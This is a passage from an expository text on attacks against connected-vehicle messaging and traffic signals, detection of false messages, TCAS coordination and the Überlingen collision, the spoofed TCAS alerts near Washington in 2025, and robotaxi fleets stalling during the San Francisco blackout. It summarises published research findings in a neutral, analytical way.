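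Other attacks involve a *ghost vehicle*, which exists only in messages. If a ghost seems to brake just ahead, the car that receives the messages may brake hard, and a real car behind may run into it. One device can also pose as many vehicles at once, which security researchers call a *Sybil attack*. This could make an empty road appear jammed. Pseudonyms make the attack easier, because a car has to hold several valid identities to protect its owner's privacy.

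A false satellite signal can make a car send false messages even when the car itself has not been compromised. The car calculates the wrong position, signs it and broadcasts it. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) cites simulations by Anagnostopoulos and colleagues in which such spoofing disrupted both remote driving and the methods that cars use to locate themselves together. One false signal may also reach several cars, so their errors can be correlated.

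Gaber and colleagues measured the effect of false messages on simulated traffic. Their scenario had 1,870 cars, of which 374 were attackers and 150 others changed speed in response to messages. They ran the same hour eleven times: once without attacks, once with each of nine groups of attacks, and once with all nine together.

There were 66 collisions without attacks and 105 with false reports of speed and related motion. In one of the 105, a stationary car reported a speed of 46 m/s (166 km/h). The car behind it sped up from almost a standstill and hit it two seconds later at 6.6 m/s.

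The other nine attack runs produced between 60 and 76 collisions. Gaber and colleagues ran each case only once, and chance alone would often move a count of 66 by about eight, so those differences mean little. Even in the run with 105 collisions, only 17 involved a car that was acting on a false message at the time. The simulator also switched off a car's normal check for a safe following speed while the car was obeying a message-based command. A real car with working radar would probably not have driven into the stationary one.

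The experiment also showed how an error can spread through true messages. A stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating. Car A acted on the report, began to move, and truthfully broadcast its own movement. Car B received that message, which would have passed a check for accuracy, and began to move too.

### One false report at a traffic light

Insiders can also mislead roadside equipment. The Intelligent Traffic Signal System (I-SIG), which the US Department of Transportation sponsored, sets green lights according to the positions and speeds that approaching cars report. Engineers tested it at real intersections in Arizona and California, and it cut total delay by 26.6 percent.

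Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018), in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control*, investigated what a single false reporter could do to I-SIG. They assumed that the certificates worked perfectly and that the attacker used its own identity. It did not even have to be in traffic, and could be parked at a nearby gas station. They took 873 snapshots of simulated traffic and tried every possible false position and arrival time on each. With the system's default settings, the most harmful reports increased total delay by 68.1 percent. Relative to an intersection without I-SIG, the delay was then

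(1 − 0.266) × (1 + 0.681) ≈ 1.234

or 23.4 percent worse.

Chen and colleagues found two reasons why one car among more than a hundred had so much influence over a system designed to minimize everybody's delay. First, the roadside computer was too slow for the full planning algorithm, and the simplified version gave too much weight to a single late arrival. Second, as long as many cars have no radio, I-SIG has to estimate where they are from the reports of cars that do, so one false report can add a whole queue of nonexistent cars to its estimate.

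They then ran hour-long simulations of a real intersection, using traffic they had counted from video. Delay rose by 46 to 193 percent in seven of eight settings. In the eighth, where every car had a radio and the computer planned further ahead, it rose by only 5 percent. In one of the jams, 22 percent of drivers needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally took half a minute.

Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew how I-SIG worked. In *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks*, Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who could only observe the traffic and the lights, and had to build an approximate model of the system. One false vehicle per planning decision increased delay by 19 percent, and up to ten increased it by 23 percent. If I-SIG's 26.6 percent reduction in delay also applied at their simulated intersection, a 19 percent increase would cancel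 about half of it. Huang and colleagues also note that separate hardware in the signal cabinet prevents conflicting green lights, so false messages at an intersection of this kind cause delay rather than direct crashes.

### Checking messages against physics and sensors

The simplest way to catch an insider is a plausibility check. In an example from Rochester Institute of Technology, a car that reports moving 300 miles in ten seconds is either faulty or deliberately sending false data. Finer checks predict each message from the previous one. For example, a car that reported a steady 20 m/s should be two meters farther along a tenth of a second later. *Physics Joins AI* (Ghiro, Pezzoni and colleagues, 2025) describes rules that rate a reported position as fully plausible if it misses the prediction by less than 20 percent of the expected distance, and completely implausible if it misses by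 more than 30 percent.

Such rules fail when the false numbers agree with one another. A ghost that moves like a real car can pass them all, and so can a replayed message, because it was true when another car first sent it. Ghiro and colleagues therefore combined their rules with a small neural network and tested both on VeReMi, a public collection of simulated messages from traffic in Luxembourg.

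| | True messages flagged as false | False messages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 9.5% | 13.6% |
| Neural network alone | 1.0% | 6.3% of replays of one neighbor's messages, at most 0.4% of other types |
| Both combined | 0.0% | 6.2% of replays of one neighbor's messages, at most 0.3% of other types |

The paper attributes some of the errors on true messages to the data, in which cars report only once a second and can turn a corner instantly.

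A wider range of attacks is harder to catch. The detectors that Ansari and colleagues built for VASP scored at least 80 percent on the standard measures against only 37 of its 68 attacks. By their count, detectors from one older project did that well against 11 attacks, and those from another against one or two. The comparison favors the new detectors because the older projects included only 20 and 5 attacks.

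Someone who knows how a detector works can also attack the detector. Shahriar and colleagues trained neural networks to recognize normal driving and flag anything unusual, with a false-alarm rate of about 1 percent. They then changed true data by 1 percent, in whichever direction made it look most unusual to the network. The false-alarm rate of single networks rose to about 50 percent on average, while random errors of the same size didn't increase it at all. An attacker could use such false alarms to hide real ones or to get a car that sends true data reported.

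Averaging the scores of at least five networks mostly kept false alarms below 5 percent, because changes that fooled one network seldom fooled the others. The opposite attack, disguising false data as normal, failed even against single networks. Using different networks made the detector's errors less correlated, but if every car carried the same set, a change that fooled the set would fool every car.

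Checking messages against on-board sensors avoids some of these problems, because an attacker can put any number into a message but can't make a solid object appear in front of a radar. The check exposes a ghost directly ahead, though perhaps only after the car has started to brake. It fails beyond the sensors' range or when a truck blocks their view.

Shen, Wan and colleagues, in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, addressed the range problem for traffic signals. Roadside cameras see about 100 meters, but radio messages arrive from more than 300, so a false reporter can claim a position outside the cameras' view. Their detector starts with the cars the cameras can see and works outward, using a standard model of how drivers follow one another to estimate where more distant cars should be. It caught at least 95 percent of attacks, with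 a false-positive rate of no more than 7 percent. Because the jams these attacks cause take about 18 minutes to build up, the detector could also wait several seconds for doubtful cars to come into view, which a car that receives an emergency-brake warning can't do.

### False alarms at ten messages a second

Even a very accurate detector can give too many alarms. If a car has 50 others in radio range and each sends ten messages a second, the car checks 500 messages a second, or 1.8 million an hour.

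| Error rate per true message | False alarms per hour in one car |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 18,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 180 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.8 |

A detector that is right about 99.99 percent of true messages would give a false alarm every 20 seconds.

Even a detector that never misses an attack may raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one message in 10,000 is false, and the detector catches it but also flags one true message in 1,000. Out of 10,000 messages, it flags one false message and about ten true ones, so about ten out of eleven alarms are wrong. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Cybersecurity-Enhanced Connected and Automated Vehicle System* (2026) reports up to 96 percent accuracy in detecting attacks with data from a real roundabout in Michigan. Tests on real traffic data are valuable, but the accuracy figure alone isn't enough to work out how many alarms would be false.

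Waiting for several suspicious messages in a row reduces false alarms, but errors tend to cluster, so it helps less than it would if they were independent. With independent errors, an error rate of 1 in 100 would fall to 1 in a million for three consecutive messages. But a car that loses its satellite signal under a bridge may send several odd positions in succession. The neural network that Ghiro and colleagues use also evaluates each message together with the previous four, so one odd message can affect five results. Waiting for the third message also adds 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 5.6 meters.

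Another remedy is to check fewer messages. *MIRAGE* (Ka, Yeke and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for fake emergency-brake warnings that looks at braking events instead of applying the same general checks to every message. If a car received ten such warnings an hour, an error rate of 1 in 100 would cause only one false alarm every ten hours.

### Trust scores, votes and revocation

A *trust score* reflects evidence gathered about a sender over time. Plausible messages raise the score, suspicious ones lower it, and receivers ignore a sender whose score falls too far. An insider can defeat this by behaving well until the attack. For example, VASP includes a ghost that drives normally toward its target and then brakes.

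Trust scores can also harm honest cars. Twardokus, Ponicki and colleagues, in *Targeted Discreditation Attack against Trust Management in Connected Vehicles*, point out that a receiver can't tell whether a failed signature check has a malicious cause. An attacker can therefore ruin an honest car's reputation by making its signatures fail these checks.

Pseudonyms weaken trust scores further. A car changes its certificate about every five minutes, and its neighbors then no longer recognize it, so a bad reputation lasts only until the next change. If receivers distrust every unfamiliar car to prevent this, honest cars also lose their good reputations with each change.

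Nearby cars can also vote to exclude a car if enough of them flag it as suspicious. This works only if each car has one vote. Suppose 15 honest cars are near an intersection and one device can use 20 certificates at once. The device then has 20 of the 35 votes, enough to protect itself and exclude any of the others. Honest votes may also be correlated, because cars with the same detection software tend to make the same mistakes and a false satellite signal can mislead many cars together.

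A car that detects false messages sends them as evidence to a misbehavior authority, which investigates and can add the sender's certificates to a revocation list. Cars that have received the list ignore messages signed with those certificates. Although neighboring cars can't link one of the sender's pseudonyms to the next, authorized organizations can, which lets them revoke all of its certificates at once.

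This takes far too long to help the first victim, who has to decide within a fraction of a second whether to brake. It can also punish the wrong car. A car misled by false satellite signals sends false positions with its own valid signature, so the evidence against it is the same as if it had sent them deliberately.

Pseudonyms create a dilemma between privacy and accountability, because whatever helps nearby vehicles track an offender also helps them track everyone else. Letting only an authority link a car's pseudonyms shifts this dilemma to the authority, because other drivers can't track the car but its owner has to trust the authority not to.

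### Breaking up a platoon

A *platoon* is a line of closely spaced vehicles that share control messages. False messages are especially dangerous in a platoon, and *Attention in Motion* (2025) notes that they can do even more harm when they come from the leader. The followers can't simply ignore the messages, because they are too close together to rely on their own sensors. In simulations by Ghiro and colleagues, a platoon at 100 km/h had gaps of about 15 meters, while cars driving independently needed about 35.

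Their protocol provides a fallback:

1. A car that detects a false message from a platoon member warns the others.
2. The followers stop using messages to control their gaps and use radar instead.
3. They slow down slightly until each gap has grown to about 35 meters.
4. They switch to ordinary adaptive cruise control, which needs no messages.

In a demonstration with four vehicles, this took about 23 seconds. Ghiro and colleagues then simulated eight kinds of false message, with 100 runs of each experiment. For three kinds, including a frozen position and a pretended stop, every run without the protocol ended in a collision and no run with it did. Three other kinds never caused a collision, even without the protocol. The remaining two were replayed messages, and the protocol made those collisions less common but didn't eliminate them. The cars usually detected the first false message and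 seldom needed more than five, which took half a second.

A single flagged message starts the break-up, so false alarms matter here too. In a platoon of four, each vehicle checks 30 messages a second from the other three, so the platoon makes 120 checks a second, or 432,000 an hour. To limit needless break-ups to one every ten hours, the detector could make no more than one error in about 4.3 million true messages. The 0.0 percent rate in the table above is rounded, so the actual rate could be 0.04 percent, which would mean more than 170 false alarms an hour. Ghiro and colleagues expect their rules to work better with ten messages a second than with the one a second used in that test, but the required improvement is large.

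An insider can also force a platoon to break up by sending an obviously false message. A break-up is much better than a crash, but the platoon loses its short gaps. *PRIME Platoon Restructuring for Incident Mitigation and Exclusion* proposes excluding the offender and rearranging the platoon instead. This is harder if the offender isn't physically in the platoon. *Securing Cooperative Vehicular Platooning* shows that an attacker can join a platoon by radio without driving in it, and proposes physical challenges that a new member must pass.

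The break-up also has to begin before an emergency, because cars following the braking protocol at gaps of 10 meters don't have 23 seconds to move apart once the front car has braked.

### Warnings about what a car cannot see

A car could protect itself from most false messages by acting only on those that its own sensors confirm, but it would then lose much of the benefit of V2X. In the relay test, for example, the third car would have lost the two seconds it gained from the relay if it had waited for confirmation.

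Treating warnings and reassurances differently makes more sense. A reassuring message, such as a car's report that it is moving quickly out of the way, should never make the receiver drive less carefully than it would have without the message. This rule would have prevented the crash in which a car sped up toward a stationary one. It would also remove the danger from a falsely reported low speed at an intersection, because the receiver would approach as carefully as if it had received no message.

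An unconfirmed warning can justify a mild response. Suppose a car is traveling at 25 m/s, can brake at 8 m/s², and receives a warning two seconds before its sensors can confirm it.

| Response to the warning | Distance to stop |
|---|---|
| Brake fully at once | 39 m |
| Brake gently (2 m/s²) for two seconds, then fully | 74 m |
| Wait two seconds, then brake fully | 89 m |

Gentle braking saves 15 of the 50 meters that the car would lose by waiting. If the warning is false, the car has slowed only from 25 to 21 m/s, which gives the driver behind a good chance to react. The car still gets part of the benefit of warnings about hidden dangers, and a false one does less damage. But a false warning can still slow every car that receives it, so a persistent attacker could hold up a whole road.

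Platoons can't follow the rule about reassurances. Their members drive 15 meters apart only because messages assure them that it is safe.

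## Aircraft that agree which way to turn

Airliners avoid one another using unsigned messages, unlike connected cars, which sign theirs. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is an on-board computer that detects other aircraft by radio and, in an emergency, instructs the pilots to climb or descend. It works independently of air traffic controllers, as a last resort when they have failed to keep two aircraft apart.

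Suppose two aircraft are flying toward each other at the same height. They will pass safely if one climbs and the other descends, but may still collide if both climb or both descend. Neither crew has a reason to deceive the other, but if each tossed a coin, they would choose the same direction half the time. "Keep right" works for two drivers who meet head-on because it sends them to opposite sides of the road, but "always climb" would send both aircraft the same way, so two computers running the same software have to arrive at different answers.

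The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, says in a booklet on TCAS that engineers began work on collision avoidance after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Early designs that needed no cooperation from other aircraft proved impractical, largely because two aircraft need a reliable radio link to coordinate opposite maneuvers. US law has required TCAS on airliners with more than 30 seats since the end of 1993.

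### From detection to opposite directions

An encounter between two aircraft with TCAS goes through these steps:

1. *Interrogation.* TCAS sends out radio queries. Other aircraft answer with their altitude through their transponders, the automatic radios that they already carry for ground radar. The delay of the reply gives the distance, and a directional antenna gives a rough bearing.
2. *Time to closest approach.* TCAS divides the distance by the closing speed. Two aircraft that are 10 nautical miles apart and closing by 0.2 miles a second have 50 seconds left.
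3. *Traffic advisory.* If the time is short and the difference in height is too small, a voice announces "traffic, traffic". The pilots look for the other aircraft but do not maneuver yet.
4. *Choice of direction.* If the danger persists, TCAS models a climb and a descent and picks the one that gives more vertical separation. It avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough separation without doing so.
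5. *Exchange.* TCAS sends its choice to the other aircraft as a restriction. If it has chosen to climb, the message rules out a climb for the other. Usually one aircraft detects the threat slightly earlier, and the other takes the remaining direction.
6. *Tie-break.* Occasionally both choose the same direction at the same moment. Each aircraft's transponder has a unique address, and the aircraft with the higher address reverses its choice.
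7. *Resolution advisory.* A voice announces "climb, climb" or "descend, descend". TCAS assumes that the pilots will respond within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. It keeps checking and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the advisory.

The German accident bureau, BFU, investigated a collision over the town of Überlingen. Its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) gives the thresholds for cruising aircraft as 48 seconds for the traffic advisory and 35 seconds for the resolution advisory.

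An arbitrary number is a good way to break this tie because aircraft at cruising height have free air above and below, so neither crew loses anything by descending instead of climbing. TCAS can therefore remove the conflict without deciding who is harmed. For the three cars with too little room to stop, the choice depended on whose harm counted more, and an arbitrary number could not have settled that fairly.

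TCAS also works when the other aircraft has a transponder but no TCAS. It then chooses a direction alone, and the maneuver may fail if the other aircraft moves the same way. It can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

### How much risk TCAS removes

Mid-air collisions between airliners are too rare to measure directly how much TCAS reduces them, so the estimates come from models. The FAA estimates that the number of near mid-air collisions with TCAS is less than 10 percent of the number without it. That figure includes some that TCAS causes, for example by moving an aircraft that would otherwise have missed. The web page *Airborne collision avoidance system* gives a more cautious estimate for Europe, a roughly fivefold reduction in collision risk.

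One figure measures near-collisions and the other collisions, but together they suggest that TCAS removes between 80 percent and a little over 90 percent of the risk. The benefit depends on accurate altitude reports, on pilots responding as the software models, and on the other aircraft not maneuvering in a way that defeats the advisory.

### Two plans over Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. A Boeing cargo plane with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at about 36,000 feet, and their paths crossed at a right angle over southern Germany, in airspace controlled from Zurich.

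One controller was on duty there because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice managers had tolerated for years. He was moving between two desks with separate radar screens and radio frequencies because a delayed Airbus needed guidance to a nearby airport. Technicians working on the system had disabled the visual collision warning and the direct telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes ahead and tried to call Zurich eleven times, but could not get through.

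TCAS detected the conflict as designed. When the aircraft were 9.94 nautical miles apart and closing by about 0.2 miles a second, they had 49 seconds left, and both crews received a traffic advisory. The BFU reconstructed what followed from the flight recorders:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly |
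| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev's crew begins to descend. At the same moment its TCAS announces "climb" and the Boeing's announces "descend" |
| 21:34:58 | The Boeing's captain switches off the autopilot and starts to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
| 21:35:10 | The Boeing's TCAS announces "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller doesn't hear it |
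| 21:35:24 | The Tupolev's TCAS announces "increase climb" |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. A copilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, and the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot raised it again eight seconds before the collision, but he was an extra pilot with no official role on that flight. The controller had also told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. Once the controller saw the Tupolev descending, he thought he had solved the problem and turned his attention back to the Airbus.

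A simulation by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization, showed that the first pair of advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would also have prevented the collision if TCAS had issued no advisories.

A rough calculation shows how the two plans clashed. An aircraft that responds as TCAS assumes moves about 700 feet up or down in 35 seconds. If both start at the same height, their vertical separation when their paths cross is:

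| | Boeing stays level | Boeing descends |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev climbs** | 700 feet | 1,400 feet |
| **Tupolev stays level** | 0 feet | 700 feet |
| **Tupolev descends** | 700 feet | 0 feet |

The controller wanted the Tupolev to descend while the Boeing stayed level. TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. Both plans were meant to keep the aircraft apart, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided.

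Coordination failed because one party followed a different coordinator, but a second coordinator doesn't always cause a collision. The controller could have told either aircraft to climb or to descend. Two of those four instructions, a climb for the Tupolev or a descent for the Boeing, would have matched the TCAS advisories. The danger arose because TCAS couldn't take the controller's instruction into account and the controller's screen didn't show the advisories.

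The two TCAS computers also coordinated their advisories with each other, but each crew heard only its own. The Tupolev's TCAS had received and stored the Boeing system's selection of a descent, but the voice in the cockpit announced only "climb". The BFU found that the Tupolev's crew had not considered that the other crew had very likely received the opposite advisory.

When TCAS instructed the Boeing's crew to descend faster, they complied, as their training required, which further reduced the height difference between the two aircraft. The safety of following a shared protocol depends on the others following it too.

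### Why the crews had different rules

The documents on TCAS conflicted on whether a controller's instruction or a TCAS advisory took priority. The Tupolev's operations manual described following the controller as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control but also said pilots should not delay their response to an advisory. International procedures left pilots free to use their best judgment. There was a clear warning against maneuvering opposite to an advisory, but it was in an annex of mostly technical specifications.

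The Boeing's operator based its training on an FAA circular that told pilots to respond to an advisory immediately. Each crew therefore had good reason to accept the rule it followed. Hammond and colleagues' language models had the same problem, because they were trained on different customs for letting an emergency vehicle pass.

The weakness was already known. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) described seven real encounters, including five in which a poor response to an advisory reduced safety. In the first, a controller gave an instruction opposite to the advisory. The bulletin urged all crews to follow advisories, but EUROCONTROL was still preparing it when the collision happened.

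### One order of precedence

Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that pilots obey a resolution advisory even if a controller gives a contrary instruction before, during or after it. The only exception would be an advisory too dangerous to follow. Pilots must now follow an advisory at once, whatever the controller has told them.

There are good reasons for crews to follow TCAS over the controller. TCAS exists for cases in which the controller has already failed, so giving the controller precedence would defeat its purpose. It also updates every second, while the Zurich radar screen refreshed every 12 seconds. And it can instruct both crews almost simultaneously, while a controller has to speak to one after the other.

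The rule also has to cover crews that doubt an advisory. In 2004 the BFU recommended that pilots never maneuver opposite to an advisory, even if they decide not to follow it. The table shows why. If the Tupolev had ignored both instructions and stayed level, the Boeing would have passed several hundred feet below.

Even with a precedence rule, a controller may not know what the aircraft are doing, so the BFU also recommended sending advisories to controllers automatically. Pilots were supposed to report them by radio, but the Boeing's report came 23 seconds after its advisory, and another call drowned out part of it.

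### Letting the computers change their minds

TCAS could already reverse an advisory in 2002, but it didn't over Überlingen. The software allowed a reversal only if at least nine seconds had passed since the first advisory, at least four remained, and the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in height in the new direction. These conditions were deliberately strict, because pilots would stop trusting a system that kept changing its instructions. But the Tupolev and the Boeing descended almost together, so they never met them.

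Before the accident, engineers had developed a change to the reversal rules so that a crew following the protocol would adjust to one that had broken it. In EUROCONTROL's simulation, the modified software reversed the advisories, and the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had then climbed.

The change was added to the standard in TCAS version 7.1, which the FAA says was approved in June 2008, six years after the collision. The new logic recognizes when two aircraft are climbing or descending together because one crew isn't following its advisory. Until operators upgraded, every aircraft with version 7.0 had the same gap in its software, a common cause of failure that no crew could have noticed in normal flight.

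Version 7.1 also replaced the ambiguous announcement "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". The old phrase always meant that the pilots should climb or descend more slowly, but some did the opposite.

TCAS's successor, ACAS X, replaces hand-written rules with tables that engineers calculate in advance from a model of how aircraft are likely to move. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) lists only TCAS 7.1 and two ACAS X variants as meeting the current European requirement. European authorities had not approved the variants for drones by April 2025. ACAS X may produce better advisories, but both crews still have to follow them.

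### An aircraft that nobody could see

On the morning of March 1, 2025, pilots approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received advisories about an aircraft that apparently did not exist. The alerts continued for three hours. *Unknown Target*, a paper that Longo, Ratto and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026, reconstructed the alerts from radio recordings and from the messages that aircraft broadcast automatically during an advisory.

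They found eight aircraft that reported resolution advisories and two that reported only traffic advisories. In an April letter, two senior members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) counted ten resolution advisories and three go-arounds, in which a crew breaks off a landing and climbs away. Their count included Coast Guard aircraft.

The pilots received advisories to descend, and two of them put their height at about 1,200 feet. TCAS doesn't issue a new "descend" advisory below 1,100 feet above the ground, so these advisories came at almost the lowest height possible. Engineers added that limit to keep TCAS from directing aircraft into the ground, but it also limits the harm a false signal can do.

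A month earlier, an Army helicopter and an airliner had collided near the same airport, killing 67 people, so crews there would have taken any collision warning seriously.

### Test, interference or attack

At a Senate hearing on March 27, Senator Ted Cruz said that the Secret Service and the Navy had been improperly testing counter-drone equipment. He said the Navy had used the same radio band as TCAS, although the FAA had warned both agencies against it. When Cruz asked the FAA's acting head, Chris Rocheleau, whether this was accurate, Rocheleau answered, "Yes, sir, that is correct," FlightGlobal reports.

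The letter from the U.S. House of Representatives adds that the FAA analyzed the radio spectrum and traced the false alerts to Secret Service equipment at a nearby military site. It says the Secret Service allegedly operated the equipment outside the agreed limits and without notifying the FAA.

Longo and colleagues say the event is consistent with a deliberate attack. They rule out a technical fault because aircraft from two manufacturers, built between 2004 and 2021, all behaved the same way. The supposed intruder's altitude was also unusually constant, at 2,300 feet in all but four of 110 broadcasts.

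Longo and colleagues then consider where the signals came from. The distances that the aircraft measured didn't point to one place, as they would have if the source had been an ordinary transponder standing still. A real aircraft moving along with each airliner would have fitted the distances. But no pilot saw one, even though visibility was good and the intruder seemed to be only about 370 meters away, and it didn't appear on the controllers' radar. They conclude that the most likely source was a transmitter on the ground that made itself appear closer than it was. In a shielded laboratory, they made a false aircraft appear 1.9 kilometers closer to the receiver than their transmitter was.

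This is strong evidence of what the signals did, but weak evidence of who sent them or why. The laboratory test shows only that such an attack is possible. Longo and colleagues acknowledge that locating a transmitter does not identify its operator, since an attacker could have chosen a site that would cast suspicion on the government. They also note that counter-drone equipment could in principle create false traffic to keep aircraft out of a protected area.

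The "interference" and "attack" accounts conflict less than those words suggest. Random noise is very unlikely to have made eight aircraft report an intruder at the same altitude for three hours, so the equipment probably sent signals that TCAS could read as valid replies. Government counter-drone equipment remains the best-supported source, because the FAA's spectrum analysis and its acting head's testimony both point to it. It is still unclear whether anyone meant to create a false aircraft.

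### Why TCAS accepts unsigned replies

TCAS accepts unsigned replies because its designers wanted it to work with equipment that aircraft already carried. According to the FAA, some collision avoidance systems of the late 1960s and early 1970s would have protected an aircraft only against others with the same equipment. V2X radios have this problem now. TCAS used existing transponders, so it protected even its first users against most other aircraft.

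The drawback is that TCAS accepts any signal in the right format. The false aircraft near Washington appeared to have an older transponder, whose replies contain an altitude but no unique address or error check. TCAS doesn't exchange directions with such aircraft, so the false signals didn't have to imitate that exchange. The signals affected each airliner separately, but they all came from one transmitter.

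Signatures alone wouldn't solve this as long as TCAS accepts unsigned replies from older transponders, because an attacker could imitate one. If TCAS rejected all unsigned replies, it would stop protecting airliners from collisions with real aircraft that have old equipment. Fixing this would require new equipment on nearly every aircraft.

In January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory on attacks against TCAS. CISA considered the attacks unlikely outside a laboratory and said no mitigation was available. Longo and colleagues dispute both points.

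### Finding the transmitter

Their proposed mitigation doesn't block false aircraft. It locates the transmitter so that somebody can switch it off. When TCAS issues an advisory against an aircraft with an older transponder, the airliner automatically broadcasts the intruder's apparent distance and bearing. The method combines these broadcasts as follows:

1. It discards bearings that disagree strongly with the rest.
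2. It scatters 1,000 guesses about the transmitter's position over the area that the first broadcast suggests.
3. With each further broadcast, it gives more weight to the guesses that fit and less to those that don't, allowing for a falsified distance.
4. It reports the area where the well-supported guesses cluster.

In simulations of the kind of attack that best matched the Washington data, the median error was 855 meters. The method assumes a single, stationary transmitter. When the simulated transmitter moved, the median size of the reported area grew from 5 to 155 square kilometers, so an operator can see that the assumption is wrong instead of searching the wrong place.

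For the Washington alerts, the best estimate of the transmitter's location was about 900 meters from the center of a restricted zone around the vice president's residence. Longo and colleagues also give the zone a likelihood of 94.1 percent relative to that estimate, which means that the zone fits the data almost as well as the best location does. It does not mean that there is a 94 percent chance that the transmitter was inside the zone.

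Broadcasts from only two aircraft narrowed the search to 4.3 square kilometers within 40 minutes of the first alert. That area should contain the transmitter with a probability of only 33 percent. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an area with a probability of 95 percent would cover about 32 square kilometers. Even the larger area would have been a helpful start, because the alerts continued for more than two more hours.

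The method fails if the attacker imitates a newer transponder, because the broadcast then contains an address but no distance or bearing. Longo and colleagues propose adding both to the broadcast, and also sending a broadcast for traffic advisories. The current standard has unused message types that could carry this information.

### What pilots and controllers could check

Pilots and controllers had evidence that did not depend on TCAS. The pilots looked outside and saw nothing, and the controllers found no matching aircraft on radar. The tower told one crew it knew of no traffic between them and the airport, and asked another about an alert the aircraft ahead had reported. A single crew couldn't have known that TCAS was showing other crews the same intruder at the same height, but the controllers heard from all of them.

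These checks could reveal the pattern but not cancel an advisory. A crew has about five seconds to respond, too little time to search the sky and ask the tower. A crew can also miss an aircraft that is there, and so can radar. The rule that followed Überlingen forbids controllers from overruling TCAS. Because it makes crews follow advisories without hesitation, they follow false ones too.

After several false alerts, controllers could in principle have asked arriving crews to switch TCAS to a mode that gives only traffic advisories. The crews would still have received warnings but no instruction to descend near the ground. But if a real aircraft had then strayed into one crew's path, the two crews would have had to choose their directions without coordination between their computers.

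## Robotaxi fleets that stopped together

Unlike an airliner in flight, a robotaxi can stop and ask a person for help. If the traffic lights at an intersection are dark, the car should enter only when it is safe, but it also shouldn't block the road. When its software can't determine whether entering is safe, the car can't meet both requirements on its own. A remote employee can often check the scene and confirm that the way is clear, and the car then drives on.

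A rule to stop and wait for an answer causes little disruption when only one car follows it. But the cars in a fleet all depend on the same employees and the same connection. In San Francisco in December 2025, the employees received more requests than they could answer, and in Wuhan in March 2026, the connection probably failed.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had hundreds of cars in the city. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the service, asked for an explanation, and Waymo (2026) answered in a filing on January 30.

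Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. In some cases, the car also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for a reply. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post Waymo published in the days after the blackout, says that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its operations and that they worked well in smaller outages.

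The filing gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first signals go dark, but the cars have no notable trouble |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests far exceed the usual number, and replies slow down |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up parking and recalling the cars |
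| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, an average of nearly two per car. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and after the rest, somebody retrieved it.

Waymo notes that dark signals did not cause all of these stops, and that heavy traffic, erratic drivers and ordinary merges also held cars up. But a car stuck behind another Waymo that was waiting for a reply would also count as being in heavy traffic, so some of the other stops may have resulted indirectly from the confirmation rule.

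The fleet blocked streets that day even though most of its crossings at dark signals went well. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, so even if all 1,593 long stops had happened there, about three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no long stop.

The 96 percent figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a car that drove on after forty minutes would count the same as one that drove on after two. The commission had asked how long the stops lasted, but the filing gives no durations.

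### Requests that arrive faster than answers

An example with invented figures shows how quickly such a system can fail. Suppose 20 remote assistants each need one minute per request, so that together they answer 20 a minute. If 30 requests arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute:

backlog = (requests per minute − answers per minute) × minutes

After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting. A car that sends a new request then waits 15 minutes while the assistants work through those 300 at 20 per minute.

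A smaller outage would have given little warning of this. If requests arrive at random and some take longer to answer than others, standard queueing theory gives these average waits:

| Requests per minute | Wait for an assistant |
|---|---|
| 15 | 2 seconds |
| 19 | 45 seconds |
| 30 | 15 minutes after half an hour, and still growing |

Doubling the requests from 15 to 30 a minute makes the wait hundreds of times longer. A company that had experienced only the smaller outages would reasonably have concluded that it had enough staff.

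The backlog also outlasts the surge. If requests fall back to 15 a minute, the assistants reduce the backlog by only five a minute and need another hour to clear it.

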